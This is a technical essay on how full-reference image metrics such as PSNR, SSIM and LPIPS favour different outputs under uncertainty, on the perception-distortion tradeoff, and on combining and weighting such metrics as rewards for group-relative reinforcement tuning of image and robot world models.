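An exact copy of the true image gets a perfect score on every full-reference metric, so tuning on PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS would give the same result if a model could always produce that copy. But the input rarely determines the true image. Four past frames and a list of robot actions may not determine whether the gripper catches a cup or knocks it over, and a blurred photograph is consistent with many sharp ones. When several true images are possible, the output with the best expected score depends on the metric.

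### One uncertain pixel

Suppose the input leaves one pixel in doubt. Its true value is 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4, and the model must output a single number $c$ between 0 and 100. The average errors are

$$\mathrm{MSE}(c) = 0.6\,c^2 + 0.4\,(100-c)^2 = 2400 + (c-40)^2$$

$$\mathrm{MAE}(c) = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,(100-c) = 40 + 0.2\,c$$

MSE is lowest at 40, the mean of the possible values. MAE is lowest at 0, their median.

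| Prediction | MSE | MAE | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 40 | infinite |
| 5 | 3,625 | 41 | 23.9 dB |
| 40 | 2,400 | 48 | 14.7 dB |

The pixel never takes the value 40. *SSIM against MSE* gives the equivalent for a picture: when a model's input doesn't determine whether a region holds a sharp edge or a flat patch, the output with the lowest MSE is the average of the two, which is a blur.

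The same problem arises in forecasting. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared two forecasters. A statistician who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, and a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). She did worse on absolute error despite having far better information because she forecast the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. If she had forecast the median, which was a little under half the mean here, her absolute error would have been 0.86.

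In the pixel example, PSNR ranks predictions exactly as MSE does for any one true value, yet a prediction of 5 has an average PSNR 9 dB higher than a prediction of 40, despite its higher MSE. This happens because PSNR is logarithmic. A prediction of 5 is nearly right 60% of the time, with a PSNR of 34.2 dB, and badly wrong 40% of the time, when its PSNR is still 8.6 dB. A prediction of 40 is never close, and its PSNR is either 16.1 or 12.6 dB. A prediction of 0 has an infinite average PSNR because it is sometimes exactly right.

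*TVRN* (2026), a method that drops video frames and later reconstructs them, averages MSE over the frames before taking the logarithm, because some frames can have no error, which would make their PSNR infinite. *AudioLift* (2026), which animates a head from a single photograph, calculates PSNR for each frame and averages the results in decibels. Both ways of averaging are legitimate, but they have different best predictions.

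The difference shrinks when a frame has many pixels that are uncertain independently of each other. PSNR takes the logarithm after averaging over the frame, by which point large and small pixel errors have largely averaged out. With five independent pixels like the one above, predicting 40 for all of them scores slightly higher than predicting 5, at 14.40 dB against 14.32 dB. With 10,000, the frame's MSE is almost the same every time, and predicting 40 is clearly better, at 14.3 dB against 12.5 dB, much as it is on MSE. The errors don't average out when one event determines many pixels together. If the whole region depends on whether the gripper catches the cup, it behaves like a single pixel, and predicting the more likely outcome gives the higher average PSNR.

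### Contrast under MSE and SSIM

SSIM and MSE disagree about how strongly to draw a pattern that the model has only partly worked out. Take one window and suppose the prediction has the right average brightness. Let the true contrast, meaning the standard deviation of the pixels, be 1. Let $s$ be the predicted contrast and $r$ the correlation between the two patterns. The covariance is then $rs$, and without SSIM's small constants the two metrics are

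$$\mathrm{MSE} = 1 + s^2 - 2rs = (1-r^2) + (s-r)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2rs}{1+s^2}$$

MSE is lowest at $s = r$, so the less accurately the model can predict the pattern, the fainter it should draw it to minimize MSE. The slope of SSIM is $2r(1-s^2)/(1+s^2)^2$, which for positive $r$ changes from positive to negative at $s = 1$, so SSIM is highest at full contrast even when the prediction is poor.

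With $r = 0.5$, the prediction with the lowest MSE has half the true contrast, an MSE of 0.75 and an SSIM of 0.40. Full contrast raises SSIM to 0.50 but also raises MSE to 1, an increase of 1.25 dB. In general, full contrast multiplies the lowest MSE by $2/(1+r)$. The two metrics conflict mainly where the prediction is poor. At $r = 0.1$, full contrast raises MSE by 2.6 dB, while at $r = 0.9$ it raises MSE by only 0.2 dB and barely changes SSIM, from 0.895 to 0.900.

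SSIM's constants reduce the conflict in faint textures. If the true pixels vary by only 10 grey levels and $r$ is 0.5, SSIM with its usual constant is highest at about 80% of the true contrast.

*Associations among Image Assessments as Cost Functions in Linear Decomposition* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) proved a version of this for a model that builds an image patch as a weighted sum of a few stock patterns. The MSE-best and SSIM-best sums use the same patterns and differ only in their weights, which are smaller in the MSE-best sum by a factor of exactly $r$. In this setting, choosing SSIM over MSE raises the contrast without changing the pattern. A neural network is more flexible, but the result may help explain why the SSIM-only and PSNR-only runs in *Persistent Robot World Models* had such similar LPIPS scores.

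### What LPIPS features keep and discard

LPIPS is also a squared error, but between network activations instead of pixels. Write $\psi(x)$ for the scaled and weighted activations of an image $x$, and $m$ for their average over all the true images $X$ that the input allows. For an output $\hat x$, the expected distance splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \psi(X)-\psi(\hat x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \psi(X)-m\rVert^2 + \lVert m-\psi(\hat x)\rVert^2$$

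The output affects only the last term, so the best output is the image whose activations are closest to the average activations. That image is usually not the average image, because the network does more than add and scale.

For example, a true row of pixels might be equally likely to be 0, 0, 100, 100 or 0, 100, 100, 100, so that it has a sharp edge in one of two places. Predicting the average row, 0, 50, 100, 100, gives a pixel MSE of 625, while predicting either sharp row gives 1,250 on average. The ranking reverses if the metric instead compares the largest jump between neighbouring pixels, which measures the edge's sharpness but not its exact position. That jump is 100 in both true rows and 50 in the average row, so the average row has a squared error of 2,500 and either sharp row has none.

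Real networks have many such features and lose information in similar ways. After each filter, they set negative responses to zero, so a filter for dark-to-light edges gives the same zero for a flat patch and for a light-to-dark edge. Pooling then merges neighbouring positions. LPIPS also scales the activations at each position to length 1, which preserves the mix of features but not their overall strength. Activations of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do activations of 6 and 8. Other filters and earlier layers keep some of the information that one step loses, so LPIPS still responds to changes in position and contrast, but less than a pixel error does.

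A network's features retain mainly the information needed for its original task. In developing LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or to predict some colour channels from others matched human judgements about as well as networks trained on classification, while networks with random weights did much worse.

Some metrics map many different images to the same activations, and Ding and colleagues point out that the information this discards can still matter to a viewer. A model can then change the picture without lowering its score, which becomes a practical concern when the metric is used as a reward.

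### The perception-distortion trade-off

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all compare an output with one true image. A viewer who has never seen that image can only judge whether the output looks real. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that closeness to the true image and realism in general conflict.

In their setting, nature draws a true image $X$, the model sees an incomplete or damaged version $Y$, and it produces $\hat X$, possibly with some randomness. Distortion is the average of any full-reference measure $\Delta(X, \hat X)$. Perceptual quality is the distance $d$ between the distribution of all real images, $p_X$, and the distribution of all outputs, $p_{\hat X}$. Blau and Michaeli justify this choice with a game in which a judge sees one image, equally likely to be real or generated, and says which it is. The best possible judge succeeds with probability

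$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. In the pixel example, a model that always outputs 40 loses to the judge every time, since real pixels are never 40. A model that always outputs 0 has a total variation distance of 0.4, and the judge succeeds 70% of the time.

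The perception-distortion function is the best realism available within a distortion limit $D$:

$$P(D) = \min_{\text{models with }\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\,\le\,D}\; d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

For any distortion measure, $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, because a looser limit on distortion allows everything a tighter one does. If $d$ is convex in its second argument, as total variation is, then $P(D)$ is convex too. Near the low-distortion end, a small further gain in accuracy then requires a large loss of realism.

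Those facts alone would allow a curve that is flat at zero, with no conflict. Two other theorems address this possibility, assuming that the input does not determine the true image. If a single estimator has the lowest distortion, it may produce the right distribution for one problem, but an arbitrarily small change to the problem can break the match. If several estimators tie for the lowest distortion, at least one produces the wrong distribution. Ties are likely for feature-based measures because different images can share the same activations.

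The conflict remains even when the output is sharp. Blau and Michaeli added noise to images made up of handwritten digits and some blank squares, then denoised them in two ways. The estimate with the lowest MSE was blurry. The single most probable estimate was sharp, but it filled up with blank squares as the noise grew. Always predicting 0 in the pixel example is the same mistake, because 0 is a possible value but the output never includes a white pixel.

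"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" shows that a model can achieve perfect realism, meaning $p_{\hat X} = p_X$, with an MSE at most twice the minimum, an increase of about 3 dB. The proof uses a model that draws its output at random from the true images consistent with the input, according to their probability given that input. The truth and the output are then independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared distance of each from that distribution's mean is the minimum MSE. Because the draws are independent, the cross term vanishes and the two errors add up to twice the minimum.

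In the pixel example, such a model outputs 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4. Its output differs from the true value with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and each mismatch has a squared error of 10,000. Its MSE is therefore 4,800, twice the 2,400 of a constant grey output.

Blau and Michaeli also plotted the realism of 16 methods for enlarging photographs against their distortion, using six different distortion measures. In every plot, no method had both low distortion and high realism, and the most realistic methods had nearly double the lowest MSE. This pattern fits the theory, although results from 16 methods can't rule out a method that has both, and realism was measured with NIQE, a no-reference metric.

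### Later refinements

The factor of two is a ceiling, and the actual price is often lower. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for MSE when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism. This distance is the root mean squared change needed to turn one distribution into the other by the cheapest route. With $D^*$ for the minimum MSE and $P^*$ for the distance between the real images and the MSE-best outputs,

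$$D(P) = D^* + (P^* - P)^2 \quad \text{for } P \le P^*$$

Every point on the curve is a weighted average of two outputs, the one with the lowest MSE and the most accurate perfectly realistic one. In the pixel example, the lowest MSE, $D^*$, is 2,400, and that output's distance from the real distribution, $P^*$, is the square root of 2,400, about 49. Averaging a random draw equally with grey gives 20 or 70. This halves the distance to the real distribution and raises MSE to 3,000, a quarter of the increase that perfect realism requires.

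Freirich and colleagues also showed that random drawing often adds more error than perfect realism requires. It is the best way to achieve perfect realism when each component of the image is either fully recoverable from the input or not recoverable at all, as in the pixel example. Partly recoverable detail can be made realistic with less error. If the detail follows a bell curve and the model's estimate correlates with it at $r$, restoring the estimate's full contrast gives it the right distribution. This multiplies the MSE by $2/(1+r)$, the factor from the SSIM calculation, so at $r = 0.5$ perfect realism raises the MSE by 1.25 dB, compared with 3 dB for random drawing.

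The shape of the curve depends on the measure of realism. An output of 20 or 70 is halfway to real under Wasserstein-2, but under total variation it is no better than constant grey, since real pixels take neither value. Freirich, Weinberger and Meir (2024), in *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics*, proved that total variation gives a curve made of straight segments for signals with finitely many values, whatever the distortion measure. For the pixel, starting from random draws, the most efficient first step is to replace white with grey, which lowers MSE by 3,600 per unit of total variation. Once no white is left, replacing black with grey lowers MSE by only 1,600 per unit.

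Recent work extends the theory to compression, where the encoder chooses what information the decoder receives. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) shows that the increase in error there depends on how "perfect realism" is defined. For a stream of independent, normally distributed values with variance 1, coded at one bit per value, the minimum MSE is 0.25 without a realism requirement. If each decoded value, taken alone, must have the right distribution, their formula gives 0.268, an increase of 7%. If the whole decoded stream must have the right joint distribution, and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, the MSE is 0.5, double the original minimum. The doubling is a special case of a general formula that Qu and colleagues published in 2025.

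In video, Chen and Khisti report that requiring realism over all the frames so far gives smoother motion but lets errors persist from frame to frame, while requiring it one frame at a time makes errors easier to correct. They also report that under a realism requirement, the best encoder assigns some bits to every component of the signal, including faint fine detail that a pure MSE encoder would drop.

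*Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) cautions that not everything carries over from restoration to compression, because compression limits the number of bits. But the split into a minimum error plus a squared distance does have a counterpart in compression. *A Self-Coupling Gaussian Extremal Inequality for Information-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026) uses it to compare other sources with the Gaussian case, which Chen and Khisti describe as the worst for a given variance. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) and *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) develop ways to move along the restoration curve with existing kinds of generator.

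### What the theorem does not cover

LPIPS compares an output with the true image, so in the theorem it is a measure of distortion, as PSNR is. When an LPIPS-tuned model has a low PSNR, the two measures conflict because they have different best outputs. The theorem's trade-off does not explain this conflict or predict its size.

The theorem limits how far a model can be both accurate and realistic, but a model well short of that limit can still improve on both. This may be how Wu and colleagues improved all four of their metrics at once while also reducing the repeated frames.

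The 3 dB bound is specific to squared error. In the pixel example, random draws raise MAE only from 40 to 48.

A larger limitation is the definition of perceptual quality as the distance between the distributions of generated and real images. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) notes that this is a widely accepted modelling assumption which nobody has derived from first principles. Under this definition, a model that ignores its input and returns random real photographs is perfect. The definition also treats real images as the ideal, but people do not always agree. *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* (Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which raters compared 20,193 original image patches with four artificially enhanced versions of each. Raters often preferred the enhanced version, and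 they judged one or more of the four worse than the original in only 1,270 cases. A generator tuned to please such raters would move away from the distribution of real images.

### How far two rewards pull a model apart

A difference between two metrics' best outputs affects the tuned model only if training moves the model towards those outputs. GRPO trains only on outputs sampled from the model, and it uses each output's reward only relative to the rest of its group. If two rewards give every group the same normalised advantages, they produce the same updates and, with the same random draws, the same model.

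The correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of rewards within a group measures how far apart they are. Normalised advantages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so for a group of $G$ samples with advantages $A_i$ under one reward and $B_i$ under the other,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(A_i - B_i)^2 = 2(1-\rho)$$

For the earlier group of four samples with MSEs of 10, 20, 40 and 80, the MSE and PSNR rewards differ only in spacing and have a correlation of 0.96. Rewards can also be correlated when the metrics rank the samples differently. Suppose two metrics both space four samples evenly, but the second reverses the order of the best two and of the worst two. The correlation is still 0.6, and both rewards make the same two samples more likely and the other two less likely. This is one way that tuning on a single metric can improve several.

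Small differences in spacing can add up, though. Return to the uncertain pixel and suppose that each group contains the outputs 0, 40 and 100. Whichever value is true, MSE and MAE put the three in the same order. Averaged over many recordings, 60% with a true value of 0 and 40% with a true value of 100, the advantages are nevertheless different:

| Reward | Output 0 | Output 40 | Output 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
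| Negative MSE | 0.00 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Negative MAE | +0.23 | +0.03 | −0.26 |

The MSE reward pushes the model towards 40 and the MAE reward towards 0, in line with the best output under each metric.

With only two samples per group, the size of the gap between their rewards has no effect in GRPO. The better sample gets +1 and the worse one −1 under any reward that ranks them the same way. If the two outputs are 0 and 40, then 0 scores higher in 60% of recordings, so GRPO favours 0 even when the reward is negative MSE, on which 40 is better on average. Larger groups, such as the 16 in RLVR-World, preserve more of the spacing between rewards.

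The range of outputs a model can produce also limits the effect of tuning. If the model can produce 0 or 100 but never grey, every squared error is exactly 100 times the absolute error, so the two rewards have identical advantages. Both lead the model to output 0 every time, which lowers MSE from 4,800 to 4,000 and MAE from 48 to 40, and removes all the white pixels. Similarly, if a generator samples only sharp frames at the start of tuning, an MSE reward has no blurred frames to reinforce.

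Developers can measure $\rho$ before tuning by sampling groups from the base model and scoring them on both metrics. A value near 1 means the first updates will be nearly the same under either metric. This initial value is less reliable for predicting later updates, because the samples change as the model does.

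## Choosing the reward

When two metrics favour different outputs, a developer has to choose one to tune the model on or decide how to combine them. In the fullest comparison of single metrics, Ding and colleagues (2021) tuned models with each of eleven metrics as the loss, then asked people which results looked better.

### A good judge can be a poor target

Researchers usually test a metric by checking whether its scores agree with people's ratings of a fixed set of distorted photographs. Optimisation is a harder test, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, which may include kinds of image that were not in the set.

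Ding and colleagues therefore began with a recovery test. They took a photograph $x$ and an image of pure random noise, then adjusted the noise to reduce its distance from $x$ under a metric $D$:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y D(x, y)$$

The search can compare its result with the original photograph and change every pixel freely, so the correct answer is known. Optimizing a reliable target should recover that photograph.

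Ding and colleagues tried 17 metrics, each time starting from noise and searching for an image that scored better against a photograph. The final image always scored far better than the noise. With metrics such as DISTS, NLPD and MS-SSIM (SSIM calculated at several resolutions), the search recovered the photograph, but with many others it ended at a badly distorted image. When the search started from a JPEG-compressed copy of the photograph, it made the mildly damaged picture visibly worse with some metrics, even as the score improved.

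A search can fail in this way because it gets stuck at an image that no small change improves, or because several different images share the best score. GTI-CNN, a neural-network metric, has the second problem because it discards so much information that many distorted images have the same features as the true one.

### What people preferred

The main experiment used ten of the 17 metrics, along with MAE. The networks had to remove heavy noise, correct motion blur, enlarge photographs fourfold, or compress them to about a quarter of a bit per pixel.

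Twenty-five people aged 18 to 22 then compared the results for 20 photographs. They saw two outputs, with the true image between them, and chose the better one. There were 4,400 pairs, and at least five people judged each. A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into a score $\mu$ for each network, such that the probability of a viewer preferring network $i$ to network $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\mu_i}}{e^{\mu_i}+e^{\mu_j}}$$

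| Task | MAE | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS | Lowest of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.65 | **0.70** | 0.45 | 0.39 | −2.04 (GMSD) |
| Deblurring | 0.20 | 0.32 | 3.10 | **3.23** | −2.75 (GMSD) |
| Super-resolution | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.88 | **2.50** | −2.04 (CW-SSIM) |
| Compression | 1.53 | 1.58 | 2.35 | **2.61** | −4.26 (CW-SSIM) |

Only differences between scores matter. In deblurring, DISTS leads MAE by 3.03, which corresponds to a 95% chance that a viewer prefers the DISTS result. In compression, the lead is 1.08, which corresponds to a 75% chance. MS-SSIM and MAE came first in denoising, but MS-SSIM's lead of 0.25 over LPIPS corresponds to only a 56% chance.

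Ding and colleagues attribute the split to differences between the tasks. Denoising mostly means separating the picture from the noise, and metrics that favour smooth results work well for that. Networks tuned on LPIPS or DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas, where it could be mistaken for texture. The other three tasks require the network to supply detail that the input has lost, and metrics based on network features did best on those.

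MS-SSIM had no statistically significant advantage over MAE on any task, although it matches people's ratings far better on the standard datasets. Six other metrics (VIF, CW-SSIM, FSIM, GMSD, VSI and NLPD) scored below MAE on all four tasks. Every network had started from MAE training, so switching to one of these six brought no improvement and often made the images visibly worse. FSIM, VSI and GMSD rely heavily on how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and networks tuned on them produced false ripples beside edges.

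VSI is the clearest case against choosing a reward by its benchmark results. On TID2013, a standard collection of 3,000 damaged photographs, VSI's scores had a rank correlation of 0.897 with people's ratings, compared with 0.670 for LPIPS. Yet LPIPS was the better training target on every task.

### Agreement with people after optimisation

Ding and colleagues also ranked the eleven tuned networks by each metric and compared each ranking with the viewers'. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

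| Metric | What it compares | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | pixels | 0.527 | 0.164 | 0.309 | 0.455 |
| MS-SSIM | local structure at several resolutions | 0.564 | 0.127 | 0.455 | 0.346 |
| VIF | information kept from the true image | 0.273 | 0.600 | 0.418 | 0.018 |
| CW-SSIM | local structure, tolerating small shifts | 0.382 | 0.418 | 0.091 | 0.018 |
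| MAD | visible errors and local frequency statistics | 0.418 | 0.455 | 0.346 | 0.382 |
| FSIM | edges and similar low-level features | 0.236 | 0.054 | 0.091 | 0.127 |
| GMSD | strength of local brightness changes | 0.091 | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| VSI | features weighted by how much they attract the eye | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.091 |
| NLPD | a model of early vision | 0.491 | 0.127 | 0.200 | 0.309 |
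| LPIPS | network features | **0.709** | 0.855 | **0.782** | 0.782 |
| DISTS | network features, tolerating resampled texture | 0.346 | **0.891** | **0.782** | **0.855** |

With eleven networks to rank, a correlation has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level. Seven of the 44 correlations do, and all seven are for LPIPS or DISTS.

These correlations are low partly because nearly every metric gave the top rank to the network tuned on it. For eleven items, the rank correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2/1320$, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. GMSD ranked its own denoising network first, but viewers ranked that network last, so $d$ is 10, which lowers the correlation by 0.45. A metric that people would trust on ordinary images can therefore agree with viewers much less once a network has trained on it.

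The same four researchers designed DISTS, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, since LPIPS, which other people designed, came close to DISTS on most tasks. A larger reservation is that the study used losses, which give a network a correction for each pixel. GRPO only reweights pictures the model already produces, so it may take longer to reach the strange images that the recovery test exposed. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that metrics that failed to recover the photograph may still help to adjust a system within a narrow, well-controlled range of outputs.

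### Rewards with and without the true image

Newer work has tested rewards under reinforcement learning, including some that never see the true image. Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *RealSR-R1*, used GRPO to tune a model that enlarges damaged photographs. The model first describes the damage and the scene in words, then draws the picture at three levels of detail. Its reward adds four parts, three of which check the format of the answer, the description of the damage, and whether the text names the main objects. The fourth scores the pictures, and Qiao and colleagues tried three versions of it:

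- a weighted mix of the full-reference metrics PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS
- a weighted mix of the no-reference metrics CLIP-IQA, MANIQA, MUSIQ and TOPIQ
- the verdict of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, which compares the candidates with the damaged input and rates their quality, realism and consistency.

The first column of scores below is for the same model before reinforcement learning, with no reported PSNR. The other columns are for the three picture rewards. Higher scores are better, except for LPIPS.

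| Metric | Before reinforcement learning | Full-reference mix | No-reference mix | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | – | **19.89** | 17.73 | 18.29 |
| SSIM | 0.3792 | **0.4298** | 0.3595 | 0.3963 |
| LPIPS | 0.4481 | **0.3672** | 0.4781 | 0.4117 |
| MANIQA | 0.6735 | 0.6578 | **0.6869** | 0.6858 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.7096 | 0.6849 | 0.7106 | **0.7127** |
| TOPIQ | 0.7859 | 0.7633 | **0.8168** | 0.8086 |

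Tuning on the full-reference reward gives a PSNR 2.16 dB higher than tuning on the no-reference reward, so the no-reference version has about 64% more squared error on a typical image. Each reward mix also made the model worse than it was before tuning on every listed metric of the other kind, except PSNR, for which that comparison is missing. In the earlier tables' terms, the model's share of the available gain on those metrics is negative.

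Tuning on Qwen2.5-VL's assessments improved all five metrics that have a baseline value, although none of them was part of its image reward. This is better evidence of general improvement than either mix gives, since each mix did well only on the metrics it included. But people did not compare the three rewards, because Qiao and colleagues' 20 voters saw only the Qwen-tuned model and other research groups' systems.

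The choice of reward depends on whether the image has to match a specific scene or outcome. For a holiday photograph, plausible brickwork may be good enough. But a world model has to show what a robot's actions would cause, and a no-reference reward can't check that because it scores the image without comparing it to the actual result.

*Persistent Robot World Models* tested this with HPSv3, a human-preference network that scores an image against a text prompt. Robot recordings have no prompts, so the paper used "Robot arm" followed by the name of the task. LPIPS was 0.193 after tuning on HPSv3 and 0.181 after tuning on a combination of LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR. This is weak evidence against HPSv3, because the comparison uses only the metrics in the combined reward, and the run tuned on them should do better. A stronger argument is that HPSv3 scores a video without comparing it to the true frames,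 so a sharp, attractive video of the arm moving the wrong way could score well.

### What a second reward adds

Tuning on a single reward can worsen qualities that the reward doesn't measure. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) tuned text-to-image models on GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the composition the prompt asks for. The required objects appeared, but backgrounds became simple or vanished. When they added HPSv2.1, an earlier model of human preferences, as a reward, the required objects still appeared and the scenes became richer.

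They also trained models on three equally weighted rewards: GenEval, HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score for how well the picture matches the text. One can calculate from their tables how much of the available gain on each reward the joint training captured.

| Base model | Training method | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GRPO | 51% | 85% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Liang and colleagues' | 55% | 78% | 71% |
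| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GRPO | 72% | 89% | 75% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Liang and colleagues' | 66% | 73% | 93% |

One model could therefore achieve well over half of most of the gains at once. These shares may understate what is possible, because the joint runs had the same 300 iterations as the single-reward runs but split their prompts among three datasets.

Although both methods weighted the rewards equally, they favoured different ones on the larger model. GRPO favoured the preference score, while Liang and colleagues' method, which trains an extra network to estimate the reward from half-finished images, favoured GenEval.

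### What a weight does

*Persistent Robot World Models* gives SSIM and LPIPS a weight of 1 in its reward and PSNR a weight of 1/32, to bring PSNR into a range comparable with SSIM's. On the outside cameras, for example, a PSNR of 25.5 dB becomes 0.80, close to an SSIM of 0.87.

But the level of a score has no effect on group-relative training, which subtracts the group's mean. Suppose metric $m$ has weight $w_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$ within the group, and let $z_{m,i}$ be candidate $i$'s distance from the mean on that metric, counted in standard deviations, with positive values better. The candidate's advantage is then

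$$A_i = \sum_m \frac{w_m\,\sigma_m}{\sigma_R}\; z_{m,i}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the combined reward. A metric's influence thus depends on its weight times its spread in the group. The paper doesn't report those spreads, so the ones below are invented.

| | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/32 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread in group A | 0.64 dB | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Weight × spread in group A | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
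| Spread in group B | 0.32 dB | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Weight × spread in group B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

In group A, PSNR has twice the influence of LPIPS and four times that of SSIM. If the three vary independently, PSNR accounts for 76% of the variance in the reward, LPIPS for 19% and SSIM for 5%. Group B has the same weights, but LPIPS accounts for 89% of the variance, so a developer who reads only the weights would describe the reward in both groups as a balanced mixture when it isn't.

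Real metrics don't vary independently. If candidates that score better on one metric usually score better on the others, the weights matter less. If all the $z_{m,i}$ agree exactly, any positive weights give the same advantages.

The reported scores are consistent with PSNR having more influence than its weight suggests. On the wrist camera, the combined run came much closer to the best PSNR than to the best LPIPS. Anyone running such training can determine whether PSNR had this extra influence from the spread of each metric's scores across candidates, since the code already scores every candidate on every metric.

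A developer can sample groups from the base model, measure each metric's spread, and choose weights that give each metric the intended influence. In group A, weights of 1/64 for PSNR, 2 for SSIM and 1 for LPIPS would give the three metrics equal influence. The same weights would not do so in group B, and spreads also change as the model trains, so the developer needs to repeat the measurement.

An alternative is to standardise each metric within its group before adding the metrics together, which keeps their balance the same in every group. But trivial differences in one metric then count as much as large ones in another. Ignoring a metric in any group where its spread is below a set minimum would avoid this.

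Even deliberately changing the weights can have little effect. *Persistent Robot World Models* weights its three cameras equally by default. Doubling the wrist camera's weight improved wrist LPIPS from 0.3387 to 0.3357 and wrist PSNR by 0.07 dB, but lowered PSNR on the outside cameras by the same 0.07 dB. The paper calls this drop considerable, but elsewhere attributes differences of about that size to measurement noise.

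Liang and colleagues also had a problem with unequal scales, but in their extra network, which at first predicted all the rewards with a single output. Giving each reward its own output improved all three scores and raised GenEval on the smaller model from 0.424 to 0.499.

### What combining cannot do

A weighted sum of metrics is itself a metric, with its own best output and its own errors. With a weight of 1/32 on PSNR, a gain of 1 dB offsets a worsening of 0.031 in LPIPS or SSIM. The formula lets a model make this trade repeatedly, and no viewer has confirmed that the two changes balance out.

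Combining metrics helps most when they fail on different images, because a picture that scores too well on one then loses points on another. Changing the weights does not remove a weakness that all the metrics share. For example, if the model leaves out an object that covers 1% of the frame, and the pixels there are wrong by 50 levels, the MSE is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25. An error of 5 levels in every pixel, which few viewers would notice, gives the same MSE. SSIM and LPIPS also average over the frame, so adding them to MSE still gives the missing object little weight. Scoring the object's region separately would give it more weight, but this requires a way to locate the object.

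A weighted sum of metrics can also fail to select a balanced model. Suppose two metrics each run from 0 to 1, and three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If the weights add up to 1, the balanced model gets 0.45 and at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model. A developer who wants it can instead require a minimum score on one metric, for example by maximising the first metric among models that score at least 0.4 on the second.

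Ding and colleagues give an early example of a combined objective. They took DeblurGAN-v2, an existing deblurring network whose loss summed pixel error, feature error and an adversarial term, which comes from a second network that tries to tell outputs from real photographs. They replaced the first two terms with DISTS, which left fewer loss weights to set. Average DISTS fell from 0.22 to 0.18, as expected when the loss includes DISTS. The two pictures they published look sharper, but they did not show this version to their viewers.

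### Restraints on the reward

In *Bird-SR*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much two restraints change the results of tuning with the no-reference metric CLIP-IQA as the reward. They tuned two diffusion models for enlarging photographs, the small ResShift and the much larger DiT4SR. The structural restraint penalises LPIPS distance from the true image, on training pairs that include one. The semantic restraint penalises distance from the untuned model's output, measured in the features of the DINOv2 network, which capture a scene's content more than its fine texture.

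| Training | ResShift CLIP-IQA ↑ | ResShift LPIPS ↓ | DiT4SR CLIP-IQA ↑ | DiT4SR LPIPS ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.407 | 0.316 | 0.550 | 0.331 |
| Reward alone | **0.535** | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.355 |
| Reward + semantic | 0.513 | 0.377 | 0.538 | 0.338 |
| Reward + structural | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.544 | 0.326 |
| Reward + both | 0.465 | **0.314** | **0.565** | **0.322** |

Tuning ResShift on the reward alone raised CLIP-IQA by 0.128 but made LPIPS 26% worse. Fan and colleagues describe the result as severe structural distortion. With both restraints, the model kept 45% of the CLIP-IQA gain and its LPIPS returned to the base level. The structural restraint improved LPIPS more than the other one did, but it also reduced the reward more.

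Tuning DiT4SR with the reward alone lowered CLIP-IQA, the metric it was meant to raise, from 0.550 to 0.541. Fan and colleagues write that the reward alone improved the perceptual scores significantly, which is true of ResShift but not of DiT4SR's CLIP-IQA score. DiT4SR seems to have needed the restraints for the training to work.

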